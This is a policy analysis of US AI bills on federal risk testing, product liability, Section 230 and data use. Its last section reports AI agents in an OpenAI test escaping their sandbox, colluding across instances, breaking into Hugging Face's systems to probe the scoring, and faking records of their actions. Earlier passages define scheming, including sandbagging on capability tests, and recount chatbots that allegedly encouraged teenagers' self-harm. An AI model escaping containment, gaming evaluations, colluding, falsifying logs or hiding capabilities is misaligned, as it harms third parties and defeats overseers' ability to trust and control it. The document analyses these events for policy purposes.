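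The secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program and would then offer developers standardized, classified tests. Some of the testing would be done by red teams, groups that attack a system as a real adversary would. The bill requires them to match the expertise of "sophisticated malicious actors" and to use jailbreaks at least as good as those they expect in the real world. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Where feasible, outsiders would run their own assessments and some evaluations would be blind. Every participating developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

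Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. It would also suggest any changes to federal agencies that permanent oversight might need, including a new agency. The secretary would revise the plan at least once a year, but Congress would not have to vote on it.

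The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If a bill with these terms became law on January 1, 2027, the department would have to set up the program by April 1, the plan would be due on December 27, and the program would end at the start of 2034. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to hire testers, obtain models, test them and turn the results into a proposal for governing the whole industry, so the yearly revisions will probably be more useful than the first plan.

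### What the testers would look for

The tests would collect data on how likely a system is to bring about an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this as an incident that involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
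- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
- scheming behavior;
- an attempt to carry out any of these.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from rules set by its designers or operators, or changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization. The definition also covers a system that operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. It includes any other unpredictable behavior that is "harmful to humanity".

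Only that last item mentions harm. A shop's chatbot that offers a customer a forbidden discount has deviated from a rule, so it meets the definition, and so does a model that copies itself to an outside server to escape a shutdown. S. 2938 only has the government collect data on such incidents. If the bill punished them, this broad definition would be a serious flaw. A sensible tester would record the discount and the escape separately, but Congress would learn very little from a report that only counted loss-of-control scenarios.

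"Scheming behavior" is a narrower term for deceiving a system's designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A model would be scheming under the bill if it detected a test of its knowledge of biological weapons and deliberately gave wrong answers. The department would then underestimate the model's capabilities. A chatbot that lies to a customer probably isn't scheming, since the customer is neither its designer nor its operator.

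The program would also help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also counts. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would draw up options for the government, up to and including nationalization.

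Testing works much better for some of these dangers than for others. A red team can spend a week trying to make a model attack a simulated power grid, but laboratory tests reveal little about whether the model will erode labor markets, because that depends on how many employers buy it and how they use it.

Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", Biometric Update reports. He wants the government to also collect reports of adverse events after release. The 2023 framework provided for such reports, and leaving them out is the hardest of the later changes to defend, because a company can report an accident even if no one has agreed on what makes a model safe.

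### Does a model need the government's approval?

Much of the press coverage in 2025 described the bill as an approval system. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill prohibits deployment until a model meets "required safety criteria" and imposes a fine for each day without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes "testing and approval before deployment" and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

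The bill lets a developer release a model once the developer has taken part in the program and handed over what the secretary asked for. The model doesn't have to meet any safety criteria or get government approval. If the red team found that a model would help an amateur sabotage a power station, the department would put this in its report and could recommend containment measures. A developer that had met both conditions could ignore those recommendations and release the model immediately without breaking this law.

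The sponsors described the bill more accurately than most of the press did. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the first report on the bill, drew on the sponsors' memo and explained that developers would have to submit information and "could not deploy until complying" with the program's requirements.

Ball's phrase still has some merit, because the bill never defines what it means to participate. The program is supposed to "offer" testing, which suggests that a developer who cooperates has done enough. But a secretary who wanted to delay a release could claim that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The secretary could also keep asking for more material. A developer would have to go to court to find out whether any of this was lawful.

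Coyle (2025), in *Review*, calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it compels disclosure under a heavy penalty, even though it gives the department no power to regulate developers. This is a better description than "approval" or "veto". He is certain that the scheme would grow into active regulation, which seems likely because the bill requires the secretary to write a plan for that.

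Several proposals from 2026 are useful to compare with the Act. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, according to the same article. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed a bill that would require developers to show that they take reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes.

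| Proposal | Who examines the model | Must the developer take part? | Can the findings stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework of 2023 | The developer, with audits by an independent body | Yes, to hold a license | Possibly, through the license |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Yes | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days | No | No |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, for 30 to 60 days | Yes | Generally yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
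| Senate negotiators' draft | Commerce Department auditors | If the department sends them | Possibly, through a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes | Only by order of a federal judge |

S. 2938 is the only one of the compulsory schemes under which a terrible test result would not legally affect a model's release. Hartzog would presumably call it a half-measure. Its defenders can reply that Congress would at least learn of the result, and that a government with no record of testing models has little basis for deciding which ones to block.

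### Three models

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. If OpenAI trained an identical model after the bill became law, it would have no obligations to the Energy Department and could decline any request for the code or the weights.

Training Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the threshold. xAI would have to take part in the program and supply the weights if the secretary asked for them. Grok-3 was on sale before Hawley introduced the bill, but it probably wouldn't be exempt, because deployment includes providing access and xAI does that every time a customer uses the model. The law would be harder to apply if a company had published a model's weights before it took effect, because other people would already have copies and the company could no longer withhold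 access.

A developer might train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and use it only to help its own engineers write software. Because the model never leaves the developer's custody, it has not been deployed and the ban does not apply. But the duties to participate and disclose apply to anyone who takes steps to start such a training run, whether or not they deploy the model. The secretary could demand the weights while the model was still in-house, and refusing would cost the developer at least $1 million a day.

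The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) gives its author's personal view that the bill "looks great" apart from a handful of small issues. The author's main criticism is that the bill doesn't require disclosure "before training begins or before AI systems are used internally". The author worries about this because superintelligence would be dangerous even before its release.

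This reading of the bill goes too far. The duty to disclose on request has no exception for models in training or in internal use. But the secretary can only ask about a model that the department knows exists, and the bill does not require developers to announce a training run or a new internal system. Unless the department made such notices part of the program, it might not learn of an internal model until the press reported it. The author is right that the bill has no automatic disclosure at these stages, but the government would have more access than the author suggests.

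A developer could also argue that the bill's wording excludes its system. The duties cover systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably leaves out a tool for a company's own staff. The bill also defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is not yet true of a model halfway through its first training run. A court might well reject the second argument, because it would leave the words about starting a training run with almost no effect. Adding a sentence that requires notice before training would resolve the question and also address the MIRI author's objection. The case for adding one grew stronger in 2026, when AI agents escaped their developers' control.

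The definition of deployment may be too wide in another way. S. 2938 appears to treat lending an unreleased model to an outside tester as deployment, because the tester gets access outside the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, avoids this by excluding the sharing of a model with a third party when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it (Office of Representative Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

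### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

The threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations, but developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of ability because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models.

If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations when the bill becomes law, and better methods halve that number every year (an invented rate), the same ability will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, less than GPT-4 took. When the program ends after seven years, it will take about 8 × 10²³, under 1 percent of the threshold. A developer could then build a model with the ability that worried Congress and have no duty to tell anyone.

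The largest models would probably stay above the threshold, because rich developers tend to spend what they save on bigger training runs. The erosion therefore matters less for the companies Hawley talks about most than for the smaller developers behind them, who would use cheap methods to match what frontier models could do a few years earlier. DeepSeek's reported success with a fraction of the American companies' resources suggests how this might happen. If the department found that a frontier model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it would want to examine every later model with that ability, however little computation its training took.

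The bill also has no rule for adding up operations when more than one company trains a model. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is over the threshold, but neither company's share is. The natural reading is that the total counts, since the finished system took that much training, but the second company would have a reason to argue otherwise.

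Congress could define the covered systems by what they can do. An earlier bill, which AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* reproduces, did this in part. Its definition of a foundation model included both a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A definition based on capability would still work as algorithms improve. But someone has to test a model to learn whether the law covers it, and a developer who would rather not know could avoid testing.

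S. 2938 lets the energy secretary propose a new definition, which need not rely on computation. The new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, and the bill does not exempt that resolution from the Senate's 60-vote hurdle or a veto. A secretary who wanted a lower threshold would therefore face nearly the same obstacles as a senator who introduced a bill to lower it. This makes the provision a weak way to keep the threshold "calibrated to reality", which is how Biometric Update presents its purpose.

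The senators may have had good reason to make the threshold so difficult to change. Otherwise, an energy secretary who disliked the program could raise it to 10³⁰ operations and leave the program with no models to test. But the requirement would also stop a supportive administration from keeping the law up to date, which is a serious drawback for a seven-year program covering fast-moving technology. Letting the secretary lower the threshold alone, while requiring Congress to approve any increase, would have avoided most of this problem.

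### The choice of the Energy Department

The Energy Department has some clear advantages as a home for AI testing, though it is an unexpected choice. Biometric Update cites its expertise in high-performance computing and national security research, and its supercomputers, which are among the most capable in the world. Its laboratories also design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so many of their staff hold security clearances and work with secrets every day. That experience would help because a program that collected the weights of the most capable models would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

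In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the bill as bipartisan support for "rules of the road to protect the public". The MIRI author values it for building the government's technical capacity and setting a precedent for mandatory evaluation. Neither supporter compares the Energy Department with another agency as the tester.

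The obvious alternative to the Energy Department is the Commerce Department, which Reuters identifies as the agency with in-house AI safety researchers. The 2026 proposals from the Senate negotiators, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, and from Anthropic all gave Commerce a leading role. Moving the work to Energy would mean either duplicating Commerce's research staff or hiring them away.

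Either would cost money, and Coyle notes that S. 2938 provides no new funding. The department already has another large AI project, the Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research. Darío Gil, who leads it, said in 2026 that its lasting success would depend on Congress spending more on science, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Without its own appropriation, the testing program would have to compete with such projects for people and computers.

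Another problem is that the bill does not require the department to publish any test results. Senator Hawley's office promised that the program would "ensure real transparency", and both sponsors said that it would inform the public, but the tests would be classified, the reports would go to developers, and the plan would go to Congress.

Coyle, by contrast, worries that nothing stops the department from sharing what it collects, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already exempts classified information and trade secrets, so a rival could not simply request a competitor's weights. It is more likely that the public will learn too little from the program.

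The president would also have had less control over the independent body proposed in the 2023 framework than over the energy secretary, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasts the program with the Trump administration's preference for innovation over guardrails. A reluctant secretary could set up the program on time, run a few easy tests and send Congress a plan that recommended very little.

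Even a willing secretary would be promoting AI through the Genesis Mission while testing it for danger. The department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics complained that promotion came first. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency.

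## Civil liability for harm done by AI products

Even if S. 2938 left a developer free to release a dangerous model, the developer might hesitate if people injured by the model could sue. Hawley and his Democratic partners have written three bills to make such suits easier. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would remove a possible defense, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harm from AI systems, and the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let them sue over the use of their data and creative work.

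### Product, service or speech

American courts treat harm differently depending on whether it came from a product, a service or ideas. If a defective product hurts someone, the maker may owe damages however careful it was, a rule called strict liability. Someone who loses money on an accountant's bad advice has bought a service and generally has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Someone who is harmed by acting on the ideas in a book usually can't recover damages from the publisher, partly because the First Amendment protects speech.

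In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The court held that the information in a book is not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. A chatbot that tells a hiker which mushrooms are safe resembles the encyclopedia because it provides information, and the chart because the hiker uses it as a tool.

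OpenAI prefers the comparison with the book. In October 2026, it told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. After they amended their claims, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in late November (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

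In an earlier Florida case, by contrast, a court ruled that Character.AI and Google must face a lawsuit over a suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. She also sued Google as a co-creator of the technology. The companies argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

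On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

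That distinction is sensible but hard to apply to chatbots. A missing age check is plainly part of the app's design. Having a chatbot pose as a lover is also a design choice, but the chatbot does it entirely through words.

No appeals court will rule on the point in Garcia's case, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). Conway dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains. Other judges may find her ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

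### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 protects online services from liability only for information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta. If ChatGPT writes the libel, it's hard to see who the other provider would be. Brown makes this argument in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* and reports that former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the provision, agrees. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee drew the same conclusion about ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

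An AI company could argue that its model only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects this argument for false statements that did not exist until the chatbot produced them. It cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker already knows. The argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes or closely summarizes a web page, because someone else supplied most of the content.

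Courts have ruled on some related questions, with mixed results. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a 2024 case in which a federal court in California let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that AI tools that enhance or revise advertisements might fall outside Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that in the more recent of these, *Bouck v. Meta*, the judge was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges do when a defendant asks for dismissal. Courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at that early stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

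The case for new legislation depends on legal uncertainty, since no settled rule gives chatbots immunity. The Commerce Committee witness wanted Congress to act before lower courts extended Section 230's protection beyond what the text supports by following *Zeran*, a 1997 decision that read the law broadly.

### Hawley's attempt in 2023

Hawley and Blumenthal's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), a two-page US Senate bill, would remove Section 230 immunity for any civil claim or criminal charge based on conduct that "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by an online service. It would keep the separate protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

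The bill's phrase "involves the use" is broad. Suppose a discussion forum screens posts with a language model, and the model misses a libel that a user wrote. The ruling on X suggests that the forum is immune under current law. Under the bill, the victim could argue that the claim involves the forum's use of generative AI. The protection for removing posts wouldn't help, because the forum left the post up. The forum's lawyers might well advise it to stop using AI to screen posts. Chamber of Progress' *Sen. Hawley fast tracks bill to strip generative AI of Section 230* raises a similar objection about autocorrect, grammar apps and photo tools. These are good objections to the wording, and the sponsors could meet most of them by limiting the bill to content that a service's own model generated.

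On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to take the bill out of the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately. The Congressional Record (2023) contains the full debate. Hawley argued that parents should have the same power over technology companies as over Johnson & Johnson, which he said had stopped putting asbestos in baby powder once people sued. He also said that every company witness he had asked whether Section 230 covered their AI had said no, and that the bill would put that answer "to the test".

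Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. He complained that the committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or marked it up. He also feared that removing large parts of Section 230 would increase censorship, and preferred to withdraw immunity from companies that censor. On AI, he pointed to $38 billion of investment in American startups that year and warned against "unleashing trial lawyers" while the country was competing with China.

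Hawley reminded Cruz of his own earlier suggestion that letting people into court might work better than finding a thousand ways to regulate Big Tech, and asked why AI would be any different. Cruz said he was still open to liability if Congress targeted it at particular harmful behavior. Cruz's objection blocked the request, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Hawley overstated his case when he told the Senate that a parent could do nothing in court about a chatbot that recommended suicide to a child. Seventeen months later, Judge Conway let Garcia's suit proceed. Hawley's bill would not have given parents a new claim, but it would have given them certainty that they otherwise had to litigate for.

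### What the AI LEAD Act would create

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Durbin and Hawley, would create a civil claim for harm done by AI products. It classifies AI systems as products and has no compute threshold. Its definition covers almost any software that uses an algorithm to make or assist a prediction, recommendation or decision. That would include GPT-4, which falls below the testing bill's compute threshold, and a bank's credit-scoring formula.

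A claimant could win against a developer on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not take reasonable care over the product's design.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The product did not live up to an express warranty, such as a specific promise about what it does.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way.

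Liability on the defect-based ground would be strict, applying even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". On every ground, the claimant would have to prove that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. Harm includes injury, death, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

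The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A developer therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that nobody had designed its chatbot to flatter a delusional user. The definition deals well with the fact that AI developers are less able to predict what their product will do than, for example, the maker of a ladder.

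The bill's provisions on design defects need more work. A claimant who alleges negligent design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill applies this requirement only to negligence claims and does not define a defect for strict liability claims. If a court let claimants avoid the requirement by relying on strict liability, few would try to prove an alternative design.

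The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. Companies seem unable to sue under the bill, although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A bank that lost money because of a faulty AI system would probably have to rely on state law. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive claimants' rights, and foreign developers would need an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

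The bill imposes less liability on deployers, the people and companies that use or operate an AI system, than on developers. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it and so causes harm. Otherwise a court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request if the developer is a party and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place.

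That is generous to victims but possibly harsh on small businesses. If a clinic answers patients' questions with a chatbot from a startup that later goes bankrupt, the clinic could owe damages for a design it had no way to inspect. It could try to recover the money from the startup, but a bankrupt company can pay little.

The bill displaces state law only where the two conflict, and lets states keep or adopt stronger protections. It does not mention Section 230, which can block both federal and state civil claims. The Commerce Committee witness expected legislation from Hawley and Durbin to make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. If the witness meant this bill, the sponsors would need to add a sentence saying so.

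### A teenager and a chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a homework app that runs on a large developer's model. Over four months, she goes from asking the chatbot about algebra to telling it that she feels hopeless. The chatbot tells her that nobody else understands her, discourages her from talking to her parents and never suggests getting help. She harms herself and survives with permanent injuries, and her parents sue the model's developer on her behalf.

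To prove careless design under the AI LEAD Act, their lawyers would describe a safer version, perhaps one that detected repeated signs of crisis and directed her to a person who could help. A rival chatbot that already did this would be strong evidence. To prove a failure to warn, they would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The developer would struggle to argue that the danger was obvious, because the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. The warranty claim would succeed only if the developer had made a relevant promise, such as that its model was safe for teenagers.

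The developer might argue that she misused a homework tool. Under strict liability, this defense would fail if the misuse was foreseeable, and it probably was. In the 2023 debate, Hawley cited figures suggesting that almost 30 percent of young people had used generative AI to deal with anxiety or mental health.

Causation would be the hardest part. The developer would look for earlier depression, bullying or trouble at home and argue that she would have harmed herself anyway. Her lawyers need only prove that the chatbot was *a* proximate cause, so other causes don't defeat the claim. But they still have to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot would have made a difference.

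If the app company had used the model as the developer intended, the court would dismiss the company from the case. If the company had removed the model's crisis responses without permission and turned the model into a companion, it would be liable as a developer. The four-year limit for suing would not start to run until the girl turned 18.

Under existing state law, her case would look like *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matt and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. In California, a plaintiff who meets this test doesn't have to prove that a safer design existed. A Californian teenager might therefore find the state claim easier than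 the federal negligence claim, if she first persuaded the court that a chatbot is a product. Under the AI LEAD Act, she wouldn't have to prove that, which would help most in states where the court was likely to disagree with her.

OpenAI denies the Raines' allegations and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Of these defenses, only unforeseeable use would matter much under the AI LEAD Act's strict liability ground.

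No jury has decided between the two sides. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the cases come from several counties and concern GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and that one court will now handle their pretrial stages together. In August, about a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

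On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing OpenAI mainly of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This accusation avoids the question of whether AI is legally a product, because a company can also deceive customers about a service. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

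The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. Covering earlier harm would help families who have not yet sued, but it can't change how much care a developer took with a model released in 2024. Oddly, the Raines could use the new claim only if they could file again, because they have already sued.

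### Suits over data and creative work

Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let individuals sue anyone who used their data without express, prior consent. The bill covers any information that can reasonably be linked to a specific person, as well as copyrighted work that an individual created, whether or not the copyright is registered. Uses that require consent include training a generative AI system on the data and generating content that imitates it.

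A successful claimant would receive the actual loss, three times the defendant's profit from the data, or $1,000, whichever was largest. The court could add punitive damages and legal costs. Companies could not force claimants into private arbitration or stop them from suing as a class. Consent would be invalid if a company required it as a condition of service for data uses that the service did not reasonably need. To share the data with a third party, the company would have to name that party in a notice separate from its terms of service. Existing state laws would remain in force.

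The $1,000 minimum award per person matters most. A novelist whose book went into a training set would not have to show that she lost sales. If a hypothetical 5 million people won a class action, they would be awarded at least $5 billion, enough to make even the largest developers ask permission.

But the bill covers far more than AI, because training a model is only one example of the data uses it restricts. Read literally, it would make a biographer pay $1,000 to a living politician who had not agreed to the biography. It has no exception for journalism or research and does not mention fair use, the copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A court would probably find that the First Amendment protects the biographer, but the sponsors should have written an exception into the bill.

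The bill would also do little to make AI safer. A model trained entirely on licensed books could still encourage a teenager's despair or help someone attack a power grid. The bill would mainly move money and bargaining power from AI companies to the people whose work they use, which is an antimonopoly goal.

### The free-speech and innovation objections

Two days before Hawley's request in 2023, a coalition told Senate leaders in a letter that his Section 230 bill would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation and innovation. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, published the letter. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the signatories, so the opposition went well beyond the industry.

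The worry about speech is that a company that could be sued over any answer will make its chatbot refuse to discuss whole subjects. The chatbot would refuse to help an adult with a question about medication, or a frightened teenager who might have accepted sensible advice from it before talking to a person. Those refusals would rarely lead to lawsuits, so the company would have little reason to correct them.

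The AI LEAD Act includes a finding that it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress can't settle a constitutional question with a finding. A better answer to the free-speech objection is to limit suits to product design, as Conway tried to do. A chatbot that has no age check, or that continues as usual after a child has repeatedly described a crisis, is defective whatever opinions it expresses.

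The Florida State University suits test the limits of this reply. OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. That argument is strong where the facts were accurate and easy to find elsewhere, just as a library would not be liable for lending the gunman a newspaper. But one suit also alleges that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognize the threat. This claim about design deserves a better chance of success, because a chatbot, unlike a library, can often follow a person's thoughts over weeks of conversation.

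R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* predicts that the 2023 bill could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts". The Transparency Coalition, which supports the AI LEAD Act, notes in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that product liability and consumer protection laws go back more than 120 years and cover everything from car brakes to aspirin. Carmakers and drug companies have continued to develop new products under these laws.

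Careful AI companies can also win in court, as OpenAI did in May 2025 in a Georgia defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and its extensive efforts to reduce such errors. The ruling is reassuring about claims that depend on fault, but less so about the AI LEAD Act's strict liability ground, which would disregard those efforts if the product was defective. Strict liability and a definition broad enough to cover a credit-scoring formula make Cruz's demand for a narrower target reasonable, but they hardly justify leaving out chatbots that talk to children.

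### Suing compared with testing in advance

Liability doesn't need a regulator, so it avoids the Energy Department's problems with money and staff. Injured people hire their own lawyers, who often work for a share of the award, and a suit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no agency knew to request. A president who can dismiss an energy secretary also has no power to make a private plaintiff such as Megan Garcia drop her case.

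Liability also adapts to harms nobody predicted. A 2019 list of AI dangers probably would not have included a chatbot that posed as a teenager's lover, but Florida's wrongful death law was general enough to cover it without new legislation.

Courts act on liability claims only after someone has been harmed. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother reached a settlement almost two years later. Her suit may still have deterred further harm by making other companies more careful.

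Liability is least effective at preventing the largest harms, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, so if it thinks purely about money, it won't spend more than that on the precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

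The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this problem by making deployers liable in place of an insolvent developer. That would help after an ordinary bankruptcy, but it would not cover $5 trillion in damages. If a model caused the damage while its developer was still using it internally, there would be no deployer to sue. Congress could also require developers to carry insurance, as states require of drivers. Insurers can go bankrupt too, but they would have a reason to demand tests before setting a price.

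Testing in advance is the better tool for harm on that scale, provided the testers know what to look for and someone acts on the results. Liability could give developers a reason to act, because a developer whose model had done badly in the government's tests could hardly tell a jury that the danger was unforeseeable. The tests are classified, though, so an injured person might never see the results. The sponsors of S. 2938 could fix this by letting a judge review the test report in private and give the claimant an unclassified summary.

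## Liability when AI agents hack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Most suits against chatbot makers concern users or their families, but Hugging Face had no part in the test. The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. Congress wrote it for people who break in intentionally. Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is meant to extend it to companies whose software breaks in without their intending it.

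### What the agents did

To measure how well several models could hack, OpenAI reduced some of their safeguards and put them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models got out on July 9 and reached Hugging Face's live systems two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and counted about 17,000 actions. On July 21 OpenAI reported that its own agents were responsible. It later added that they had entered accounts on four other online services, though it found no evidence of wider effects there.

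Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records, and MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarizes their findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked records of the agents' actions. The faking was small in scale, but it matters for liability because a court would rely on those records to establish what happened.

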